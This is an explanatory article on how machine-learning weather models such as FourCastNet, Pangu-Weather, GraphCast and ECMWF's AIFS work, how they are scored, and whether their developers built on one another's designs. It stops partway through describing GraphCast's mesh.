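# Why machine-learning weather models arrived from several developers at once

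## What is a machine-learning weather model, and how is it judged?

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns in decades of past weather, without solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Between February 2022 and early 2025, several developers built models that forecast global weather about as well as the best physics-based systems, or better. The developers included the chip maker Nvidia, the Chinese technology company Huawei, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several Chinese laboratories and some start-ups. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose physics-based forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, also built one.

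### Physics-based forecasting

The established method of forecasting is numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a supercomputer solves equations for the motion of the air, starting from the current weather. Determining the current weather takes much of the effort. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million go on to the forecasting system after quality control. Most come from satellites, which measure radiation, so ECMWF has to infer temperature and humidity from it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest.

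A forecast model needs a value at every point of its grid, but observations contain errors and leave gaps, especially over oceans and deserts. ECMWF fills the gaps with a forecast that began a few hours earlier, which already contains a good guess at the present weather. Data assimilation corrects this guess with new observations, allowing for the uncertainty in both. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject describes four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), which the centre has used since 1997. The computer repeatedly adjusts the short forecast's starting state, within what the laws of physics allow, until the forecast agrees more closely with the observations in both space and time. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state and the starting point for new forecasts.

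The model then moves the analysis forward in short steps. In ECMWF's model, each step covers nine minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps. The model divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km across, on 137 levels. It solves the equations of motion directly for anything larger than a cell. Clouds, turbulence and radiation work at smaller scales, so the model uses approximate formulas (parametrisations) for their effect on temperature, moisture and wind.

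ECMWF calls its forecasting system the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and papers on machine-learning models often refer to two of its products, HRES and ENS. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast from the best available analysis. ENS is an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states and small random changes to the model's physics, plus an unperturbed control. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow, and the spread of the 50 forecasts indicates how far to trust any one of them. The machine-learning papers of 2022 to 2025 used HRES as their benchmark. ECMWF (2026) announced in May that it had removed the duplication between HRES and the ensemble's control forecast, so HRES no longer exists under that name.

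Chaos also limits how far ahead any model can forecast. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that weather in the middle latitudes is predictable to about 15 days at best, compared with about 10 now. Better models could add roughly half of the missing five days, and better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state could add the other half.

### Reanalysis and ERA5

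A neural network needs many examples of past weather in one consistent form. ECMWF's archive of old analyses is not consistent, because the centre upgrades its system about once a year and each upgrade changes the character of the output. ECMWF therefore produces a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one fixed data assimilation system over all the historical observations.

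ERA5 is the current public version, and developers trained most of the machine-learning models on it. According to ECMWF, it gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour from January 1940 to the present. Developers generally use it on a grid of 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 28 km at the equator, with 37 vertical levels. Meteorologists label these levels by air pressure rather than height. The lowest is 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), near sea level, and the highest is 1 hPa. The 500 hPa level is about 5.5 km up. The first models were trained on data from 1979 onward, around the start of the modern satellite era.

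GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model of December 2022, uses six variables at each of the 37 levels (temperature, humidity, geopotential and three components of wind) and five at the surface, which makes 227 numbers at each grid point (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). The grid has 721 × 1,440 points, so a single snapshot of the world's weather contains about 236 million numbers.

ERA5 is still the output of a physics-based model, kept close to observations. It is very good for large-scale pressure, wind and temperature well above the ground. It is much weaker for rain, because rainfall measurements do not enter its assimilation directly. Rasp and colleagues advise caution with any rain score that treats ERA5 as the truth.

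### From a six-hour step to a ten-day forecast

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, or parameters. GraphCast has 36.7 million. Its input is two snapshots of the atmosphere, one for now and one for six hours ago, and its output is the change to expect over the next six hours. If $X_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, one step is

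$$X_{t+6\text{h}} = X_t + f_\theta(X_t,\, X_{t-6\text{h}})$$

The parameters are useless at first. In training, a computer takes a pair of snapshots from ERA5, runs the network, and compares the result with ERA5's snapshot for six hours later. It squares the differences, averages them, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the average. It repeats this over and over with other dates. Lam and colleagues used data from 1979 to 2017, which contain about 57,000 six-hour steps. Nobody gives the network an equation for pressure or wind; it captures regularities because doing so reduces the error.

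A six-hour forecast is of little use by itself, so the computer feeds the network's output back in as its next input and repeats. This is called a rollout, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Errors can accumulate, because every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Lam and colleagues therefore trained GraphCast on chains of steps as well as single ones, gradually lengthening the chain from one step to twelve (three days), so that training penalised accumulated errors.

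Much of the speed of machine-learning weather models comes from making a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps instead of 1,600 shorter ones. A conventional physics-based model at similar resolution could not take six-hour steps, because the calculation would become unstable. The networks also use a much less detailed description of the atmosphere. Many have only 13 levels and a handful of basic variables, with no explicit clouds. ECMWF's essay *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* reports that a forecast takes a couple of minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about half an hour on some 50 supercomputer nodes for a conventional model. It estimates that the energy needed for the forecast itself falls by a factor of roughly 1,000.

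Machine-learning models of this type still depend on a physics-based system. That system uses data assimilation to turn the day's observations into an analysis, from which the machine-learning model starts. The training data came from the same kind of system. The network replaces only the forecast model, which carries the analysis forward. The second version of ECMWF's own machine-learning ensemble, which went live in May 2026, still takes its starting state from the ECMWF control forecast. Researchers at ECMWF and elsewhere are trying to forecast directly from observations, without an analysis, but according to ECMWF's essay, its own prototype is still less accurate than the IFS.

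### Measuring the error

The usual score for a single forecast is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and truth across all grid points. Lower is better. Because the differences are squared, one large error raises the score more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Global maps need a correction. On a grid of equal degrees the cells shrink towards the poles, and a plain average would give the Arctic far more influence than its area deserves. The standard formula therefore includes a weight for latitude:

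$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w(i)\,\bigl(f_{t,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $o$ is the truth, $T$ is the number of forecasts, and $I$ and $J$ are the numbers of rows and columns in the grid. The weight $w(i)$ is the sine of the row's upper latitude minus the sine of its lower latitude, divided by the average of that difference over all rows. This makes the weight proportional to the cell's true area.

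Suppose a map has three cells, stacked from the equator to the North Pole, and a forecast misses their temperatures by 1, 2 and 4 °C.

| Cell | Difference of sines | Weight | Error | Weight × error² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° N | 0.500 | 1.50 | 1 °C | 1.50 |
| 30–60° N | 0.366 | 1.10 | 2 °C | 4.39 |
| 60–90° N | 0.134 | 0.40 | 4 °C | 6.43 |

The last column adds up to 12.32. Dividing by three gives 4.11, and the square root gives an RMSE of 2.03 °C. Without the weights it would be 2.65 °C, because the bad polar forecast would count as much as the good one near the equator. Papers usually report such scores as a percentage difference from a baseline. If this forecast were the baseline, a second model with an RMSE of 1.93 °C on the same map would be about 5 per cent better.

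Each RMSE is calculated for one variable at one lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is made. The most common variable is Z500, the geopotential (roughly, height multiplied by gravity) of the 500 hPa pressure surface. It shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather outside the tropics. Ensembles are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is also better.

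### WeatherBench 2

Two RMSE figures are comparable only if they come from the same dates, grid and reference data, and developers' own papers differ on all of these. Lam and colleagues based their headline scores on 2018 and started GraphCast's forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC. WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark from Google Research and ECMWF, evaluates all models by the same procedure. In the original version, Rasp and colleagues used forecasts that started at 00 and 12 UTC on every day of 2020. They averaged each forecast onto a coarse 1.5-degree grid, so that low-resolution models weren't penalized for lacking detail, and computed the errors for eight headline variables, including Z500, temperature two metres above the ground, wind and rain. They reported scores for single forecasts relative to HRES and scores for ensembles relative to ENS.

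Some of the people who run this benchmark also have models in it, since members of the GraphCast team and ECMWF staff helped write the paper. However, the code and data are public, so any competitor can check the numbers.

Choosing the "truth" to score forecasts against is harder. Rasp and colleagues score most machine-learning models against ERA5, and the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis. The IFS starts from a slightly different atmospheric state than ERA5's, so scoring it against ERA5 would show an error before the forecast began. But ERA5 also gives the models that start from it an advantage. ECMWF made ERA5 in retrospect, so its state for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis can use observations from only up to three hours later. Lam and colleagues found that the extra hours changed GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5 per cent.

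That is a large effect if two models are only a few per cent apart, but it does not seem to explain the models' success against the IFS. WeatherBench 2 also includes versions of GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analysis, as a working forecast must, and their scores are very similar. ECMWF ran several of the models in real time from its own analysis in 2023 and concluded that the gains broadly persisted.

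Developers may also choose their own inputs, resolution and training years, so WeatherBench 2 tests whole forecasting systems rather than network designs. Some models were trained on data up to 2017, and the benchmark's version of GraphCast on data up to 2019. The start-up WindBorne included 2021 to 2023 in the training data for its WeatherMesh 4, leaving out only the test year. Google Research declines to name a best model in its *FAQ* because, it says, no single score suits every use of a forecast.

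### Two measures of a developer's lead

When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, it predicted protein structures far better than any rival. No weather model has had such a lead when it first appeared. ECMWF's essay highlights four papers from 2022 alone, one each from an unaffiliated researcher, Nvidia, Huawei and DeepMind. Why did several developers make progress on weather models at about the same time, when protein structure prediction had a single leader?

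There are two ways to measure how far ahead a developer is. The gap in score is how much lower its model's error is than the next developer's, for the same variable and forecast lead time. The gap in time is how many months pass before a rival matches that score. A model might have an error 5 per cent lower than any other's and be matched after only eight weeks. A wide gap in score can close within months when the whole field is improving quickly, while a narrow one can last for years when progress has slowed.

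A gap in score can grow, shrink or reverse depending on the variable and the lead time. A gap in time also depends on which dates one counts, since a team may have had a working model for months before publishing it.

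## Who published what, when, and how far did each team build on the last?

From 2018 to 2021, researchers built coarse weather networks that were far too weak for forecasters to use. Four much stronger ones came out between February and December 2022. Their teams worked largely in parallel, using the same public data and earlier research. From 2023, teams borrowed more openly. ECMWF, which had thought the approach unlikely to reach daily use, built its own model on other teams' published designs.

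### Coarse models, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF published what ECMWF describes as the first paper on replacing the whole forecast model with a neural network trained on reanalysis. They reduced ERA5 to a resolution of about 500 km, at which a few dozen cells cover Europe, and predicted only Z500. Sebastian Scher published a related experiment the same year, but his network imitated a simple climate model instead of the real atmosphere.

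Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks on reanalysis in 2019 and 2020. Their 2020 model predicted four variables on a grid of about 1.9 degrees and could run forward step by step. They mapped the globe onto the faces of a cube, because a flat map distorts the regions near the poles, and gave the network the weather at two times as input instead of one. Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey's best models of 2021 each predicted a single variable, such as the temperature about 1.5 km up, and forecast the chosen lead time directly instead of step by step. Their grid covered the whole Earth with 32 × 64 points, while ERA5's has about 500 times as many.

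Rasp had also led WeatherBench, the 2020 predecessor of WeatherBench 2, to which ECMWF contributed. WeatherBench gave everyone the same data, the same training and test years, and the same scores. In *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting*, Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2023) credited it with opening the problem to researchers from many backgrounds. They also judged the models from these years about as skilful as the IFS run on a coarse grid of around 200 km.

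### The release dates

The first of the stronger models came from outside both meteorology and the large technology companies. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) described a network that predicted six variables at 13 levels on a one-degree grid, at least 50 times as many numbers as the models of Weyn or of Rasp and Thuerey. Ryan Keisler worked on it without an affiliation, and told an ECMWF workshop that he had spent ten years in physics and cosmology and seven in industry. Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind followed within the year.

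The table gives up to four dates for each model. A preprint is a paper posted online before peer review. The weights are a network's trained parameter values, and anyone who has them can run the model. In the last column, "experimental" means daily forecasts without a guarantee of service, and "operational" means a weather service supports the forecasts as a regular product. A dash means the step did not happen or its date is uncertain.

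| Model | Developer | First preprint | Journal or conference | Weights released | Daily forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | Ryan Keisler | 15 February 2022 | – | – | – |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia and partners | 22 February 2022 | PASC conference, 2023 | by June 2023 | 2023, experimental, at ECMWF |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 3 November 2022 | *Nature*, July 2023 | by June 2023 | 2023, experimental, at ECMWF |
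| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 24 December 2022 | *Science*, 14 November 2023 | between July and November 2023 | 2023, experimental, at ECMWF |
| FengWu | Chinese academic laboratories with Shanghai's weather bureau | April 2023 | – | – | – |
| FuXi | Fudan University | June 2023 | *npj Climate and Atmospheric Science*, 2023 | – | – |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | *Nature*, 2024 | 2024 | – |
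| Aurora | Microsoft | May 2024 | *Nature*, 2025 | – | – |
| AIFS | ECMWF | June 2024 | – | 2025 | October 2023, experimental; 25 February 2025, operational |
| AIGFS | US National Weather Service | – | – | – | December 2025, operational |

A different developer came first in each column, so a claim to be first in machine-learning weather forecasting depends on the column chosen. Keisler posted the first preprint. Huawei was the first to publish in a journal, about four months before Google DeepMind. Nvidia has the best claim to the first model release, with FourCastNet. Anima Anandkumar, one of its developers, describes it in ECMWF's *How AI models are transforming weather forecasting* as the first system at 0.25 degrees and the first that its developers made open source. ECMWF ran the first operational service among the models listed here.

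Preprint dates can also mislead about who had a working model first. ECMWF ran AIFS in real time for about eight months before publishing its preprint, so ranking models by preprint date alone would put AIFS after Aurora. The preprint date is still the most useful one for judging whether one team copied another, because it is usually when rivals can first read how a model works.

### Which gaps were too short for copying?

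Keisler's preprint and FourCastNet's appeared seven days apart, too short a time for either model to have been developed in response to the other paper. Keisler says on his project page that he did the work in the second half of 2021, before either paper was public. FourCastNet had 13 authors, at Nvidia, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and four universities. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) cites Scher, Weyn, and Rasp and Thuerey as earlier attempts, and Keisler calls the papers by Weyn's group and by Rasp and Thuerey a major source of inspiration. Keisler and the FourCastNet team had read the same literature but built quite different networks.

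GraphCast's preprint came 51 days after Pangu-Weather's, so the GraphCast model must already have been finished or nearly finished when Pangu-Weather's preprint appeared. Training alone took Lam and colleagues three to four weeks, which would have left a month at most to design the model, test alternatives, evaluate the results and write a long paper. The two networks also have little in common beyond their training data. DeepMind's team did respond to Huawei's paper before posting its own, but only by adding a comparison with scores read off Pangu-Weather's published plots.

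The longer gaps gave teams more time to build on earlier work. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) came out 254 days after FourCastNet. It uses four networks, each trained for about 15 days, so training them one after another would have taken only about 60 days. GraphCast came out 312 days after Keisler's preprint. FengWu followed GraphCast by three to four months, and FuXi followed GraphCast by five to six.

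A long gap shows only that copying was possible. It is also an imperfect measure, because researchers hear about each other's work at workshops and from colleagues before they read the preprint. What each paper cites and how each model works are better evidence for the pairs with long gaps.

### From DeepMind to Keisler and back

GraphCast builds more on Keisler's model than on any other weather model. Lam and colleagues describe its architecture as "most related to" his. Both models are graph neural networks, which pass information along links between neighbouring points. They transfer weather data from the latitude–longitude grid to a more even mesh, process it there, transfer it back, and predict the change over six hours.

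Lam and colleagues also credit Keisler for part of the way they weight errors in training. A network that predicts temperature, wind and humidity together needs a rule for how much errors in each variable count. Keisler scaled each variable by how much it typically changes in three hours, and he reports that this was one of the most important choices for good performance.

GraphCast's training schedule is also similar to Keisler's. Keisler trained his network on chains of 4, then 8, then 12 six-hour steps, and GraphCast's chains ended at 12 too.

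DeepMind's team then enlarged Keisler's design. GraphCast has about 16 times as many grid points, nearly three times as many levels and more than five times as many parameters. Each of its snapshots of the weather contains about 46 times as many numbers. The team also added links of different lengths to the mesh, so information could cross long distances in fewer steps.

Keisler had taken much of his idea from DeepMind. He writes that his model "draws heavily" on a 2021 paper by Tobias Pfaff and colleagues, who had used graph neural networks to simulate physical systems such as flowing fluids. Pfaff's three co-authors, Meire Fortunato, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and Peter Battaglia, later co-wrote GraphCast. DeepMind therefore had the basic method, and the people who had developed it, before Keisler published anything. Keisler added evidence that the method worked for global weather and a set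 of choices that made it work well.

It is hard to say how much time this saved, because DeepMind's team might have applied its own method to the weather anyway, and the papers do not show when it started. But a working method had been public for ten months when the team posted GraphCast, and the team used parts of it. The team also thanks Keisler, Rasp and members of ECMWF's staff in the paper's acknowledgements, so the groups were in contact as well as reading each other's papers.

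### FourCastNet as a target

Bi and colleagues at Huawei cite Keisler, but they take Nvidia's FourCastNet as the machine-learning model to beat, and their paper begins from two weaknesses they see in it. FourCastNet treated the atmosphere as a stack of flat maps, which made it hard to represent how the levels interact. It also forecast in six-hour steps, so a seven-day forecast needed 28 of them, and the error grew with each one.

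Pangu-Weather's two main ideas address these complaints. The model treats height as a separate dimension, and it uses separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a seven-day forecast needs only seven 24-hour steps. Huawei's team adapted a vision transformer, a type of network that compares different parts of an image with one another. Nvidia's team had also started from one, but combined it with the Fourier neural operator, a method for solving physical equations. Zongyi Li, one of the method's inventors, was an author of FourCastNet.

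Huawei took the problem from FourCastNet but developed its own solution. It relied on FourCastNet less than GraphCast relied on Keisler, but FourCastNet probably still mattered, because it had shown that a network could run at ERA5's full resolution and its published scores gave Huawei's team specific results to improve on.

### The followers of 2023 and 2024

By 2023 a new team could choose among several published methods for building a model. In *Data-driven weather forecasts*, a lecture at ECMWF, Chantry (2024) traces several techniques from one model to the next.

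The clearest example is training on chains of steps. Keisler and the FourCastNet team each proposed it in February 2022, although FourCastNet's chain had only two steps. DeepMind's team found an efficient way to extend the chain to three days, and FuXi's developers at Fudan University then extended it to 15. Keisler had expected diminishing returns from chains longer than his own, but FuXi's advantage came from longer chains, and *FuXi* (2023) presents its 15-day forecasts as comparable to the average of ECMWF's ensemble.

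The practice of giving a network the weather at two moments as input also spread. Chantry attributes it to Weyn's team in 2020 and says that many others now use it. Keisler had used only one moment, and odd hexagonal patterns appeared in his forecasts after about six days. He suggested Weyn's approach as one possible fix. GraphCast also takes the weather at two moments as input.

FengWu and FuXi belong to the same family of vision transformers as Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which had been public for five months when FengWu came out and seven when FuXi did. Their developers could have taken the design from Pangu-Weather or directly from computer vision, where it was already popular. Both teams also had ideas of their own. FengWu's developers, for example, stored their model's imperfect forecasts and used them as training examples. Chantry credits FengWu, which came out less than four months after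 GraphCast's preprint, with better scores than GraphCast at longer lead times.

Other companies entered at around the same time. In January 2023, Microsoft released ClimaX, which could make global or regional forecasts at several resolutions. Alibaba had SwinRDM by June, and that month Nvidia released a version of FourCastNet designed for a sphere instead of a flat map. Chantry's timeline of the field ends with five more models and a note that the figure had become impossible to keep up to date. One of the five, DeepMind's GenCast, is the successor to GraphCast and produces an ensemble of forecasts.

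Microsoft published Aurora, its main weather model, in May 2024. Its most visible advance was a resolution of about 9 km, which matched that of the IFS. Most earlier machine-learning models had gone no finer than 28 km. Aurora appeared 17 months after GraphCast, when all the methods described so far were public, so its date doesn't show whether Microsoft could have built it without other teams' work.

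### What ECMWF expected

ECMWF made the training data, wrote the first paper, and helped create the benchmark, but it introduced its own model after the technology companies did.

In 2021 ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning that set five objectives, with Dueben as lead author. At the time, weather centres mainly used neural networks to speed up parts of a physics-based model or to correct its errors. In a later history of the subject, ECMWF called these uses "Soft AI" and "Medium AI", and called replacing the whole model "Hard AI". It wrote that ECMWF and other centres had treated Hard AI as a "scientific playground" and not as a serious alternative for daily forecasts.

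Chantry and colleagues explain the reasoning more directly. ECMWF's preliminary conclusion was that the problem was interesting but operational use was unlikely, so it was not a wise investment. Both accounts were written after the fact, but they are easier to believe because neither flatters ECMWF. The judgement was also reasonable on the evidence of the time, when the best networks performed like a much coarser version of the IFS. Others agreed. Bi and colleagues cite an earlier paper that said "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before machine learning could beat physics-based models.

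By June 2023 ECMWF's staff had changed their minds. Chantry and colleagues wrote that the situation had changed rapidly between February 2022 and April 2023, and that new contributions were arriving every few months. That year ECMWF also reached a milestone in the roadmap, its first operational use of modern machine learning, with a system for monitoring incoming observations. This was a much smaller advance than those the technology companies had made in the meantime. At the end of the article, Chantry and colleagues acknowledged that the roadmap needed some additions.

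### Running the rivals' models

In early 2023, ECMWF responded by testing the new models in real time, which no other weather centre had yet tried. It then released ai-models, the software it had written for them.

With ai-models, a single command fetches the starting data and runs the forecast. Previously, a researcher who wanted to compare two models had to install each one, find the right starting data, convert it to the right format and convert the output back. By late 2023, ai-models had public plug-ins for FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. ECMWF also added daily forecasts from all three to its public charts, along with their scores. Lingxi Xie, one of Pangu-Weather's developers, welcomed this because people could see the model's forecasts without downloading data or running code.

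The developers gained publicity and an independent check on their models, but gave up some privacy, since anyone, including a competitor, could run the models on the day's weather and see where they failed. This was partly their choice, because ai-models could run only what they had released. When Google DeepMind (2023) announced GraphCast's publication in *Science*, it presented the open code as a benefit to scientists and forecasters everywhere and cited ECMWF's live experiment as evidence that weather agencies were already using the model.

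### AIFS and the weather services

ECMWF started a project to build its own system in the summer of 2023. According to its own history, it aimed first to match the published models and then to lead the field. The team chose a graph neural network, building on the work of Keisler and DeepMind, and had a first version running in real time by October. The published designs must explain much of how the team built a new kind of forecasting system so quickly.

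AIFS borrowed more than its first network. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of several models during the South Asian monsoon, notes that AIFS has the same two-stage training as GraphCast, first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses. The second stage prepares the model for the data it will start from in daily use. AIFS also drew on transformer models, the other main family. The version that Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIFS* still uses graph networks to move data on and off the internal mesh, but uses a transformer for the processing in between.

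*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS became operational, with round-the-clock support, on 25 February 2025. That was 16 months after its first real-time run. ECMWF's team had built a working model in a few months, then spent more than a year developing further versions to turn it into a supported service. ECMWF made the operational model open source and rebuilt the underlying code as a shared framework called Anemoi, which more than 12 of its member states now use and contribute to.

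Other weather services adapted a model that someone else had already trained. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes how to continue GraphCast's training on Canada's analyses. The US weather agency, NOAA, was running GraphCast from its own starting data by 2024. It then developed AIGFS from GraphCast, and the National Weather Service put AIGFS into operation in December 2025.

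### Independent arrivals and imitations

Keisler's model and FourCastNet were developed independently of each other, as were Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. The models in each pair were published too close together for one to have copied the other, and their networks differ. However, Huawei's team designed Pangu-Weather to beat FourCastNet, and DeepMind's team used specific choices from Keisler's model in GraphCast, although the team already had the underlying method.

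AIFS and AIGFS are clearly imitations of earlier models, and ECMWF acknowledges this about AIFS. FengWu and FuXi are only partly imitations. Their developers used designs that others had made familiar, but added techniques that earlier models lacked.

Independence here means only that the teams did not copy each other. They all trained on ERA5, could read the same papers, and had access to the same new types of network from other fields in the same years. Shared causes like these can lead several teams to a result at once without any contact.

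No single developer could have held back the arrivals of 2022 by keeping its work secret. If DeepMind had not published GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, which came out seven weeks earlier, would still have appeared, and ECMWF would still have had Keisler's paper. But withholding methods and weights could have slowed some later developers, most obviously NOAA, which built AIGFS from a model that DeepMind had given away.

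## How did the first models work, and did any depend on an idea the others lacked?

FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast each have at least one component that the other two lack. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast each became highly accurate without the other's main ideas, so there was more than one good way to build a forecasting model. If one of these components had been essential to a good forecast, the developer that had it would have been well ahead until rivals could read its paper.

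The weather in one place six hours from now depends on the weather over a large area around it, so a network has to carry information over long distances. The most direct way is to compare every point of the grid with every other point. ERA5's full grid has about a million points, so each layer would need about a trillion comparisons, far too many to be practical. Every team therefore compressed the map into fewer units and then found a way to pass information between them with less computation.

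### FourCastNet's Fourier layers

Pathak and colleagues described the atmosphere with 20 maps. Five show surface conditions, namely temperature, two components of the wind and two measures of pressure. Another 14 show some combination of wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at four pressure levels, and the last shows the total water vapour in the column of air.

The network first cuts the 720 × 1,440 grid into 90 × 180 = 16,200 patches, each 8 × 8 points and about two degrees wide. It converts the 8 × 8 × 20 = 1,280 numbers in each patch into a list of 768 numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position on the map.

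A standard vision transformer would next apply attention, which scores how relevant each token is to every other token and mixes them accordingly. With 16,200 tokens, that means about 262 million scores in each layer. FourCastNet uses a Fourier transform instead, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. If $X$ is the grid of tokens and DFT is the discrete Fourier transform, the first step is

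$$z_{m,n} = [\mathrm{DFT}(X)]_{m,n}$$

Each coefficient $z_{m,n}$ gives the strength of one wave, and it depends on every token on the map. Changing one coefficient therefore changes the whole map once the network converts the waves back. In the second step, a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) adjusts the coefficients, and a "soft threshold" shrinks them all slightly and removes the weakest:

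$$\tilde z_{m,n} = S_\lambda\bigl(\mathrm{MLP}(z_{m,n})\bigr), \qquad S_\lambda(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda,\,0)$$

FourCastNet uses $\lambda = 0.01$, so a value of 0.50 becomes 0.49 and a value of 0.005 becomes zero. The third step turns the waves back into a map and adds the original tokens:

$$y_{m,n} = [\mathrm{IDFT}(\tilde z)]_{m,n} + X_{m,n}$$

Because of the added $X$, known as a residual connection, the layer only has to compute a correction to its input. Another small network then mixes the numbers within each token. After 12 such layers, a final step turns the tokens back into 20 maps of the forecast for six hours later.

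With $N$ tokens, the work of mixing grows in proportion to $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$. For 16,200 tokens, that is roughly 230,000 units of work instead of 262 million, ignoring constant factors. However, a Fourier transform treats a map as if it repeated in both directions, which is correct from east to west but wrongly joins the North Pole to the South Pole.

Training had two stages. In the first, the network predicted a single six-hour step, and it went through the training data 80 times. In the second, it went through the data another 50 times while predicting two steps, the second from its own output for the first. If $f$ is the network and $\ell$ measures the error of one step, the second stage minimised

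$$\ell\bigl(f(X_k),\,X_{k+1}\bigr) + \ell\bigl(f(f(X_k)),\,X_{k+2}\bigr)$$

All 20 variables had equal standing in the training.

At any given moment, most places are dry and a few are very wet, so a network can score well by predicting almost no rain anywhere. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate rainfall from the first one's output, using a logarithmic scale that makes it less likely to predict zeros.

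### Pangu-Weather's three-dimensional transformer

Pangu-Weather also starts from a vision transformer, but it keeps attention and reduces the computation required in a different way. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the final design. The model's input is five variables at each of 13 pressure levels and four at the surface, or 69 numbers at each grid point, along with fixed maps of terrain, land and sea, and soil type.

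Each patch is a block two pressure levels deep and 4 × 4 grid points across. The patches form seven layers of tokens, and the surface data form an eighth. This gives 8 × 360 × 181 tokens, about 520,000, each covering roughly one degree of latitude and longitude.

The network then divides the cube into windows of at most 144 tokens (two high, 12 wide and six deep) and applies attention only within each window. Information could not pass between windows if their boundaries stayed fixed, so each layer shifts them by half a window. After two layers, the network merges every four neighbouring tokens into one, so that each window spans about 24 degrees of longitude instead of 12. It restores the finer grid near the end.

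Within a window, the attention formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{SoftMax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + B\right)V$$

The network computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens, and $D$ is the number of entries in each vector in $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a relevance score for each pair of tokens, and SoftMax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each token's content, $V$, contributes to the output.

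The term $B$ adjusts each score based on the two tokens' positions. In the transformer that Huawei's team adapted, $B$ depends only on the distance and direction between them. That suits photographs, in which a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. On a weather map, neighbouring tokens represent places that are much closer together in the Arctic than at the equator, and typical winds and temperatures depend on latitude and height. Pangu-Weather therefore has a separate table of $B$ values for each band of latitude and height, shared by all longitudes.

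This multiplies the number of position parameters by 527, bringing each network to about 64 million parameters. Bi and colleagues say that it requires no extra computation and that training converges faster. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) counts Pangu-Weather among the largest weather models of its time, with about 256 million parameters across its four networks, and suggests that the transformer design may be the reason. The position tables probably account for some of that size.

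### Four step lengths

The four networks have the same design but forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. To reach a given time, a simple rule always takes the longest step that still fits. A 56-hour forecast, for example, breaks down as

$$56 = 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1$$

Combining the networks produces a 56-hour forecast in five calls, compared with 56 for the one-hour network alone. In their preprint, Bi and colleagues tested each network by itself on seven-day forecasts for March 2018. The one-hour network needed 168 calls, and its accuracy fell dramatically. The six-hour network needed 28 and also lost accuracy quickly, while the 24-hour network needed seven and stayed far more accurate.

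Under this scheme, a 72-hour forecast takes three calls, but a 71-hour forecast takes eight (24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1). For some variables, the 71-hour forecast is therefore clearly worse than the 72-hour one. Forecasts for successive hours can also be inconsistent, because they come from different chains of networks. Longer steps would reduce the number of calls further, but Huawei's team stopped at 24 hours because longer steps made the networks much harder to train.

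Each network trained only on single steps and went 100 times through all 341,880 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2017. The loss, which training tries to reduce, was the mean absolute error, so a miss of 4 °C counted four times as much as a miss of 1 °C. Under squared error, it would have counted 16 times as much. Each variable had a weight chosen so that all contributed about equally to the loss. Geopotential, for instance, had a weight of 3.00 and the north–south wind 0.54.

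### GraphCast's mesh

Like Keisler's model, GraphCast has an encoder onto the mesh, a processor, and a decoder back to the grid. Lam and colleagues give the network 474 numbers at each of the million grid points. Most are the values of the 227 weather variables at two times. The others are known in advance, such as incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, and whether the point is on land.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Dividing every triangle into four, six times over, gives 40,962 corners, or nodes, spread almost evenly over the globe, about one for every 25 grid points. The encoder links each grid point to the nodes near it and combines the data at each node.

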